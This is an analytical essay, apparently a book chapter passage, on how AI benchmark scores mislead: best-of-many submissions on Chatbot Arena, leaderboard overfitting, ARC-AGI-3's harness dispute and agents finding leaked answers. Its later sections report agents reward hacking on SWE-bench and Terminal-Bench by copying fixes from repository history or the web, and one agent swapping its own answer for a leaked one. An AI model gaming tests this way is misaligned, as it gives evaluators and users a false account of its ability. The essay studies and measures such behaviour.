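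The choice of practice problems matters in other experiments too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used problems with a controlled number of steps. Reinforcement learning raised coverage at 128 attempts on problems longer than those the model had met in pretraining, when the practice problems were just beyond what it could already do, but not on problems of the length it had met. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started with a family of programming tasks that a model never solved. The researchers first rewarded programs that passed some of the tests, then only those that passed all of them. After about 450 further training steps with hardly any success, the model suddenly found the key strategy and eventually solved nearly every task.

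Yue and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong as a general claim about reinforcement learning, but it still fits many of the maths experiments, in which a base model could already produce the solutions occasionally. A jump in the score for one attempt isn't enough to show that practice has created an ability. The base model may already have had it, and testing that model with many attempts is a way to check that takes fairly little compute. The distinction hardly matters to a user without a checker, who can benefit from a solution that turns up in most attempts but not from one that turns up once in 200. We can't conclude much from either result about novel situations, since nearly all these experiments tested models on the same kind of problem they had practised.

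### Choosing the best of many submissions

Developers can benefit from luck even if every system gets only one attempt at each item. Suppose a company makes ten versions of a model, all of which would score 80% on an endless test. On a test with 100 items, chance typically moves a score by about 4 points. The best of the ten will score about 86% on average. With 27 versions, the best will score about 88%. If the company publishes only the best score, readers will overestimate the model by 6 to 8 points, and the model will probably score about 80% on a fresh test.

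The versions usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best is real. If their true scores also varied by about 4 points, the best of ten would score nearly 9 points above the average, and about half of that gain would remain if the versions were tested again. A reader who sees only the published score can't tell how much of the gain is luck.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. On this website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

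To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, which is within the margins of error of about 20 points, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. They didn't have the ratings of Meta's private versions, so the size of Meta's advantage is unknown.

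Private tests also give companies users' questions, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a similar automated test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They recommend a limit on private versions. They also recommend publishing every score, to remove the advantage of hiding bad results, though this wouldn't remove the gain from training on the test task.

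Repeated submission causes a further problem if developers use each score to design the next entry, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A contestant could submit 1,000 random lists of yes-or-no answers, keep the lists that scored above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The combined list would score much better than 50% on the test items, but the contestant would have learned nothing about the subject and would still get about 50% on new items.

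In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard that reveals much less. It stores each contestant's best score so far and uses a step size, say one point. If a new entry beats the old best by more than one point, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it shows the old one. A contestant with a best score of 80 who submits an entry that scores 80.6 sees 80, and learns only that the entry didn't beat 80 by more than one point.

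With k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's largest error grows at most in proportion to (log k ÷ n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions could make an ordinary leaderboard's error ten times as large, but it raises the upper limit on the Ladder's error by only 26%. No leaderboard can remove the error completely, because with enough entries one will score well by luck. The Ladder also assumes that each contestant uses one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

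These are limits on the worst case, and ordinary contestants may do far less damage. When Blum and Hardt examined the entries in a real contest on the website Kaggle, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. ImageNet is a more demanding example, because researchers had reused its test pictures for years. Yet when Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test, in work that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, models scored lower but kept their ranking. Slightly harder pictures explain the drop better than years of reuse, which should have made the models tuned most closely to the old pictures fall furthest and lose their places.

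Reusing a test can do little harm partly because chance has little effect on scores when the test is large. For a model that gets 75% of 50,000 pictures right, chance typically moves the score by only 0.2 points, so even the best of 10,000 equally good models would gain less than one point. On Chatbot Arena, the margins of error were about 20 points, wide enough to include several models, so a company that submitted a few extra versions had a good chance of moving up the ranking by luck.

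## First contact with unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3 and the harness dispute

ARC-AGI-3 counts every move a system makes in an unfamiliar game, starting with the first, so a system that wastes moves scores lower even if it wins. Most tests that allow retries don't deduct marks for failed attempts, though each one uses computing time. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, after concluding that large-scale practice on similar puzzles had weakened ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

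### A game without instructions

The games, which the foundation calls environments, take place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which coloured shapes are objects or how to win.

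A new player might press a key and see a small square move one cell, which suggests that the key controls the square. If the next press does nothing, the patch of colour beside the square may be a wall. One game, code-named tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The foundation keeps the games' longer names secret because a name could reveal the goal.

ARC-AGI-3's design rules require at least six levels per game. The first is an easy introduction that random moves sometimes solve, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and required that these programs beat no level after the first.

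ARC-AGI-3's designers also tried to make practice less useful. The games require only Core Knowledge, so they contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go". Only 25 of the 135 games are public. Of the 110 private games, 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for the annual contest. The private games mostly have different mechanics from the public ones, so a developer who studies the public set should learn little about the private games beyond their format.

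To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared their solution programs. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, they treated the games as too similar. For two games with 400-line solutions, the pair fails if a single program of 400 lines or fewer solves both, which means the second game needs hardly any code of its own. The idea resembles Chollet's H(S | T), the length of what is left to write once the training solution is available. The threshold is lenient, so the check catches near copies but not closely related games. If the two 400-line solutions had 360 lines in common, the joint program would need 440 lines and the pair would pass.

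### Counting moves

For each level that a system completes, the testers compare its moves with those of a fairly efficient member of the public playing for the first time:

level score = min(1.15, human moves ÷ AI moves)²

A system that needs the same number of moves as the person earns 100%, and one that needs twice as many earns (1/2)², or 25%. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used about five times as many moves as the person, when completing the level would earn only 4%. Limiting the ratio of human moves to model moves to 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for failures elsewhere. The foundation gives the maximum level score as 115%, but its formula squares the ratio after limiting it, so the maximum is about 132%.

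Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This invented player completes the first four:

| Level | Weight | Human moves | AI moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 24 | 30 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

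The last column adds up to 6.24 and the weights add up to 15, so the game earns 6.24 ÷ 15, or about 42%. Each game's score is also capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight. Here the cap is 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, which is above the game's score and so makes no difference. A player who used half the human's moves on each of the first four levels and failed the fifth would get 88% without the cap, but gets 67% with it. The final score is the average over all the games.

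Quite different players can get the same total score. On games like this one, a player that gets stuck after completing three of the five levels as efficiently as a person could score 40%, and so could a player that completes all five but takes about 1.6 times as many moves as a person. Reasoning between moves doesn't affect the score, so the total measures how much experience of a game a system needs, regardless of how much computation it uses to make sense of that experience.

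### The rules of March 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted models on its official leaderboard to start like a person who walks into the testing centre without knowing what the games will be. Every model received the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The testers supplied no tools, though they couldn't see whether a company's service used tools internally. They also ruled out special harnesses. A model still needs software to show it the grid and pass on its moves, so the testers used the same minimal harness for every company.

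These rules target two kinds of overfitting. One, which the foundation calls task-specific overfitting, occurs when someone trains a system on the public games, or builds a harness with knowledge of them, and then tests on those same games. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Because a replay can get a perfect score, the official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games.

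Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer might train a model on thousands of similar games invented for the purpose, or add a strategy for exploring such games to the harness. If the resulting system did well on the private games, it would show only what Chollet calls system-centric generalisation, because its developers had anticipated games of that kind. The foundation considers such work economically valuable but lists the results on a separate community leaderboard.

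The foundation defended the rule against harnesses with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses while they could see only three of the games, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One, from Duke University, let a model write Python code to search the record of its past moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways.

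The harness transferred unevenly to unfamiliar games. It worked almost perfectly on TR87, which wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with, but failed on another unfamiliar game. The foundation took this as clear evidence that a harness's success on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but the two examples don't quite support that. The experiment also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send valid moves, and that a model scoring 0% on the official test could still be able to play a game about as efficiently as a person.

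### From under 1% to a dispute about memory

At launch, Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In a game with six levels, a player who completed only the introductory level, in as many moves as a person, would earn 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. The models were therefore failing most of the introductory levels or using far more moves on them than a person would.

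A small image-processing network had scored 12.58% in an earlier preview contest with three private games. It learned which actions were likely to change the picture and explored those, without any of a language model's general knowledge. The games weren't the same, so the gap between its score and the large models' scores may be misleading, but the success of such a modest program makes it less likely that the large models failed because they lacked some rare kind of insight.

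Scores stayed low through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the testers also reworded the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and about two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

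Five days after that, OpenAI published an objection, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Models like GPT-5.6 Sol write out private reasoning before giving a visible reply. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

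OpenAI reran the test with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The 13.3% and 38.3% scores are for the 25 public games, while the 7.8% is for the semi-private ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games, so the comparison can't show which model was better. The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% is more reliable evidence because the model and the games were the same both times. Any exposure to the public games was therefore the same and can't easily explain the extra 25 points.

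It is hard to say what GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings, because ARC Prize has given conflicting descriptions of which games are harder. In March it described the private games as much harder than the public ones, which fits the scores of 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the other. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

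Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if the testers reported the settings and costs clearly.

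*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a third harness, Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher level of effort and kept the better result, which raises the overall score somewhat. The same model had now scored about 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games. Under Chollet's rule, the 38% would count but the 95% would not, because Schema's designers knew the format of the test and could study every public game.

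### Two scores for one model

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize began reporting results under two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the minimal one the Standard harness. This harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's own company designed for it. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning and summarise long conversations.

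GPT-6 Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so they slightly exaggerate the adapter's effect at maximum effort and understate it at the others:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
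| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter, but more reasoning generally helps a lot with the Standard harness, probably because the model has to reconstruct its understanding of the game on every turn. In the bottom row, the adapter added more than 60 points with reasoning switched off, even though the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve. At that setting, at least, most of the gain must come from something other than preserved reasoning, such as better handling of the long record of moves.

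The adapter also made the model faster and cut the cost of a maximum-effort run from $26,000 to about $17,000. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 52% fewer per level on average, although the foundation had expected even a successful AI system to need much more exploration than a person.

By December, several other models had results under both conditions. Faisal gives these figures, except Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, which comes from ARC Prize's results list. The list doesn't label the harness, but it must be the adapter, since the model's Standard score is so much lower.

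| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The models' ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first with the adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points without it. The adapter scores are too close to the ceiling to separate the models well. The Standard scores differ more, but each comes from a single run on 55 games. Even if those games are a fair sample, a score near 70% could differ by up to about 12 points on another batch.

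Mixing the two conditions can also make progress look faster than it was. The results list has GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points in eight weeks. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points. The other 37 points came from changing the harness.

### Whether memory is help or its absence a handicap

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect score to the adapter. If the model can win only when outside software keeps track of its thinking, one might reasonably say that the software is partly responsible for the score. The foundation makes a similar case for the Standard harness. That harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and the foundation believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it.

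But the adapter contains no strategy for the games and no knowledge of their rules, so the model still has to discover both. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games with nearly the same settings, so the harness alone wasn't enough to produce the 99.9% score. That score required both the model's improvement and the memory.

OpenAI's objection belongs to an older debate in psychology about task demands, which are incidental difficulties in a test that can hide what a child knows. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to AI. In one test, they compared asking models whether a sentence was grammatical with measuring which of two sentences the models assigned a higher probability. The direct question is harder for reasons that have little to do with grammar. Across four kinds of task, models did worse when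 the incidental demands were greater, and the loss was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

GPT-6 Astra's results have a similar pattern. Without the adapter, the model scored about 80 points lower at low effort and 36 points lower at maximum effort, so the adapter's absence mattered less when the model had more reasoning available. This pattern does not hold when reasoning is switched off. An evaluator who tested only the Standard harness at low effort would have seen a score of 17.5% and might have concluded that the model was poor at learning new games.

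Whether remembering one's own reasoning is an incidental demand depends on the claim. The foundation lists four abilities that the games are meant to test: exploring, modelling how the game works, choosing goals and planning. The list doesn't include memory of one's own thoughts, and people in the testing centre could remember why they had pressed a key without having to write it down. The handicap reading is therefore more convincing for a claim about how well a model learns an unfamiliar game, and the adapter score is the better measure.

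Still, deciding what to write down is a skill. The Standard score is a better guide to how a model would do in software that calls it afresh for every step and gives it only its earlier visible output. It is also the fairer basis for comparing companies, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of everything the models can do. A low Standard score could mean that a model failed to understand the game, or that it understood the game but kept poor notes.

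The handicap argument also has limits. If every gain from better software revealed an ability that the test had hidden, Schema's 95% would count as hidden ability too, even though its designers had told the model how to approach the games. Chollet's rule is a sensible compromise because a feature that existed before the test can't contain a strategy for it. The rule will work less well if companies start adjusting their general memory features based on how they affect ARC scores.

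With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on semi-private games, so it should solve almost any new game of this general type, including games with unfamiliar rules, and usually in fewer moves than a person would need. This prediction doesn't extend far beyond the format. ARC Prize points out that these games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside a test. Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, was impressed by the model's symbolic notes about the games, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called the robustness of this ability the key question.

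### Systems built for the contest

Entrants in the annual contest may prepare for ARC-AGI-3 as thoroughly as they like, and are even expected to do the domain-specific preparation that the official leaderboard is meant to exclude. In return, their programs play the fully private games offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%.

The Duck, an earlier entry from the same team, illustrates such preparation. It won a mid-contest prize in June with Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The harness turned the game into Python variables and dropped the oldest messages when space ran out. The model wrote code to inspect the board, tried a move, looked at the result and continued. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that handmade tools had made the model play worse, and that most of the improvement came from better base models and from letting the model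 see the board as a picture. Frieder, whose agents keep their lessons in files, found no single decisive component either.

Tufa Labs' contest system scored 72.56%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness. These scores don't establish which system plays better, because the private games were different and the contest system had months of preparation for the format, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra had a bare interface. The contest score shows how well people can prepare a fairly small system for unseen games of this type. It is weak evidence of how the system would perform if the format changed.

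A score on the hidden games is much better evidence than a similar score on the public ones. By the end of July, three entries on ARC Prize's community leaderboard had reported 99% or more on the public set. Their harnesses may be excellent, but their designers could watch the system fail on a particular game, fix the problem and try again. One contest entrant, who won third place in June, found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the score on the hidden ones.

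### Practice that testers can't see

Keeping special harnesses off the official leaderboard addresses preparation in the software around a model, but a model can also be prepared during training, which the testers can't inspect. A company could train a model on many thousands of generated puzzle games, rewarding it for exploring, finding rules and correcting its mistakes. None of these games would have to match a private test game, and the testers would still access the model through an ordinary commercial service.

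The foundation's safeguards offer limited protection against training on lookalike games. It requires companies not to keep the semi-private games they receive during testing, but a company can train on lookalikes without having those games. It watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, but such training could leave the gap unchanged, and the gap is nearly uninformative once both scores are near 100%. It also tests commercial services only if they have more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that a company with many customers has to build models that are useful in general. That should discourage a company from sacrificing other abilities for ARC-AGI-3, but a company might add practice on puzzle games without sacrificing anything.

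Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 1.5% for Opus 4.8 to 30.2% for Opus 5, which made some people suspect this sort of practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with two other leading models, and improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

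Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though the test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Stating the rules before the first move is a sign of familiarity, because a player can't learn rules from a game it hasn't played. But common mechanics appear in many published games, so the familiarity could come from ordinary pretraining. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, and that a conventional puzzle may not test novelty. With so few games, a single bad result for Opus 5 could also be due to chance.

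If companies did train on similar games, the models may still have learned more than tricks. A person who has played many puzzle games will probably learn the next one faster, and most people would call that a real skill. Such training would make the score weaker evidence of competence in novel situations, because the developers would have prepared the models for this kind of task, but the skill might still be useful elsewhere. Nobody has published a comparison of two copies of a model, one trained with such games and one without, which would settle the matter.

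The order of events makes the question harder to answer from the existing scores. The models tested in March 2026 had the least opportunity to practise, since most of the games were still unpublished, but they played with the harness that OpenAI later criticised. The models tested in October and November had better memory, and their developers had had more than six months to study the format. Running Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on the semi-private games with a provider adapter would help separate the two effects. If they scored well, the harness would explain much of the failure at launch. If they still scored close to zero, the later success would have to be due mainly to changes in the models, though the experiment couldn't show whether those changes were general improvements or practice on similar games. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, will be an opportunity to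 test the leading models with their memory intact before anyone has had time to prepare.

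## Looking up answers, and disputes over agent leaderboards

ARC-AGI-3's official testers give a model no tools for looking things up. Many other tests let an agent browse the web, use a command line or read all the files of a software project, because people who do this kind of work can too. The agent may then come across the answer to a test item during the test. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task using information that the testers didn't intend to provide and that nobody would have in the real situation the test imitates. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this, and neither does using a test newer than the model, because the agent can find the answers once somebody has posted them.

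### Answers on the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often search agents find the answers to a test online. They gave three Perplexity agents the questions from GPQA, SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 hard questions written by experts. They logged every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if one of those pages was a copy of the test on Hugging Face.

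The agents retrieved an online copy of the questions and answers for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1% of the SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of the GPQA questions. Access to the original copies of HLE and GPQA is restricted, but other users had uploaded the questions and answers again, sometimes after removing the canary string. In one log, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the copy and submitted that one instead.

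Two of the agents scored higher on the flagged HLE questions than on the rest, one by more than 10 points and the other by 20. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, a drop that size on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall HLE score by only half a point. That could change the order of two closely matched agents, but it can't explain a large lead.

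The true effect may be larger, because the check counted only Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, so later pages on other sites probably also helped. But turning search off lowered scores far more than blocking Hugging Face did. Search roughly tripled one agent's score on HLE, and the experiment can't show how much of that gain came from useful background and how much from leaks on other sites.

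Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the content of pages as well as their addresses. They distinguished search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question without its answer, and pages that contain both. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions copied on many websites, their main agent found the question and answer together for nearly a quarter of the questions, and got over 95% of those right. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test.

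Finding an answer raises a score only if the agent would otherwise have got the question wrong. The main agent in the study scored 89% on MedQA without any search, so leaks there could add at most 11 points. The researchers' highest estimate of inflation is about 4 points, for 149 HLE questions, which matches the difference between the agent's score on all of them (24.8%) and its score on those for which no benchmark page turned up (20.8%). But those two scores cover different sets of questions, and on MedMCQA the agent scored higher where no benchmark page turned up (90.2%) than it did overall (87.3%). Agents may search longer when a question is hard and so find more benchmark pages. The experiment by Han and colleagues is more convincing because it used the same questions with and without the source.

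### Fixes in a project's later history

An agent can also find an answer in the files it receives. Programmers usually keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every saved change (a commit) along with the current version. SWE-bench gives the agent a repository as it stood before a bug fix. In September 2025, a manager at Meta's AI research lab reported "multiple loopholes" in SWE-bench Verified, according to The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn*. The environment still contained later commits, including fixes for the bugs in the test, and some agents had read them.

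Agents seem to have looked up answers only rarely at first. CAISI searched its own records of SWE-bench Verified with an AI tool and checked the successful cases by hand. Claude Opus 4 looked at some later commits but never at the fix for its own task. OpenAI's o3 found newer versions of the code online in 2 of 498 tasks. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases.

As a simpler check, the SWE-bench team counted how many submitted patches contained the original fix exactly. SWE-bench (2025) reports an average of 6.7% for entries on SWE-bench Verified and a maximum of 13%, leaving out one outlier. The team said it would question any entry above 20%. The outlier, an agent called Honeycomb, had a rate of 78.7%, but its developers had uploaded 2,236 patches for a test of 500 tasks. Only 16 of the 500 patches that counted matched the original fix. This check can catch exact copying, but an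 agent that reads a fix and rewrites it slightly would pass.

By 2026, newer agents were using such leaks much more often. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* reports that the company Datacurve found later history in SWE-Bench Pro's environments too. Most models did not use it, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed.

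Cursor, which makes programming tools, then audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, as Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read each transcript without knowing whether the run had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent had found the finished fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the repository's history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

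Cursor also tested models with the project's history removed and network access limited to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, which is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's finding unless that model mostly looked up fixes for problems it could have solved anyway, or the two companies' setups differed. Jain notes that agents searched for fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working.

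Opus 4.8 solved about 637 tasks, a score of 87.1%, and it had looked up the fix in roughly 400 of them. With the environment sealed, it solved only about 100 fewer. If sealing removed little besides access to the answers, the model could apparently have solved around three quarters of the 400 without looking up the fix. The share of runs in which an agent looks up an answer can therefore be much larger than the effect of those lookups on its score.

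Lookups can still change which model appears better. These are some of Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test that covers several programming languages:

| Model | Standard environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by about 3 points in the standard environment and trailed it by more than 4 in the sealed one. Cursor has a commercial interest in doubts about public tests because it promotes its own private test. But of the models it compared, its own had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the result more credible. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports a similar gap of 21.5 points for another model, GLM-5.2.

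The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed later commits from their environments. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes runs with the history removed and GitHub blocked, but warns that official copies of SWE-Bench Pro may still have the leak. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from different conditions. The agents' behaviour may also be changing again. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

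### Terminal-Bench's four cases

Terminal-Bench has had problems with both agents that look up answers and developers who supply them. *Terminal-Bench*, the paper that introduced version 2.0, describes 89 command-line tasks, each with its own computer environment, a human-written solution and tests that check the result. The tasks are public, and agents can use the internet while working on them.

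Terminal-Bench's organisers distinguish cheating by submitters from reward hacking by models. A submitter cheats by altering the benchmark to give their agent an advantage, or by giving the agent information about specific tasks. A model reward hacks when it exploits a loophole to pass a task without showing the ability the task was meant to measure, most often by finding a solution online.

- **Changed time limits.** In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted an agent called OB-1 that seemed to take first place. It had given every task 30 minutes, although most had a limit of five. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, shortened it for 3 and left 2 unchanged. OpenBlock said it hadn't known that this was against the rules, and the organisers believed it had acted in good faith. They replaced the score with a footnote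 until the company resubmitted with the correct limits. OB-1 then came first again, so the extra time can't have been the whole reason for its lead.

- **Stored solutions.** A later version of OB-1 contained solutions to the test's tasks. Monk Z (2026), in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, reports finding recordings of successful runs for 48 tasks, along with eight guides to particular kinds of task. Monk Z develops a rival agent, but the organisers confirm that OB-1 stored solutions. They removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. The 48 tasks make up 54% of the test, so an agent that could only follow the recordings might have scored over 50%.

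- **Uploaded test files.** QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, brought each task's tests with it as part of its setup. The tests don't contain a solution, but they show exactly what a solution has to satisfy. QuantFlow said the files were an accidental leftover from its own testing software. The organisers removed Pilot and invited the company to resubmit.

- **Solutions in an instruction file.** An agent called ForgeCode starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs it fetched the task's solution from the internet and put that in the file. The organisers changed the scores for those runs to zero. They give no explanation from ForgeCode's developers.

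ForgeCode's developers designed the step that wrote the file, but the agent found the solutions during the test, so the case falls somewhere between developers supplying answers and an agent looking them up. This distinction matters more for deciding on a penalty than for interpreting the score. An agent may look up an answer without its developers' knowledge, but in both cases a passed task is poor evidence that the agent could have solved it on its own.

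Tensorlake's *ForgeCode* (2026), a company blog post, shows how such a score can mislead. ForgeCode had scored 81.8% with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the post credits the harness with work that the models weren't doing. The equal scores suggest that the harness mattered, but part of its work was collecting solutions, and the organisers don't say how many runs were affected.

The organisers now require submitters to provide transcripts of all passing runs. An AI judge reads them, and any run with reward hacking gets zero. Submitters can dispute the judge's findings, and the organisers plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their own runs first. If a submitter cheats, the organisers remove the whole entry and decide case by case whether to allow another.

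Scoring each affected run as zero is a penalty that gives developers a strong reason to keep their agents from looking up solutions, but the resulting score can underestimate an agent's ability. If Cursor had applied this rule to Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, 63% of the successful runs would have become failures, and the score would have dropped from 87% to about 32%. The same model scored 73% in the sealed environment.

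Enforcing the rule also depends on how reliably a judge can detect violations. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. On one medical test, the AI judge that Wang and colleagues used found 83% of the leaked answers that people had identified and raised no false alarms, though the test had few leaks. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This is a more reliable way to measure an agent's tendency to take shortcuts, but it can't detect the use of loopholes that nobody planted.

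### Time limits

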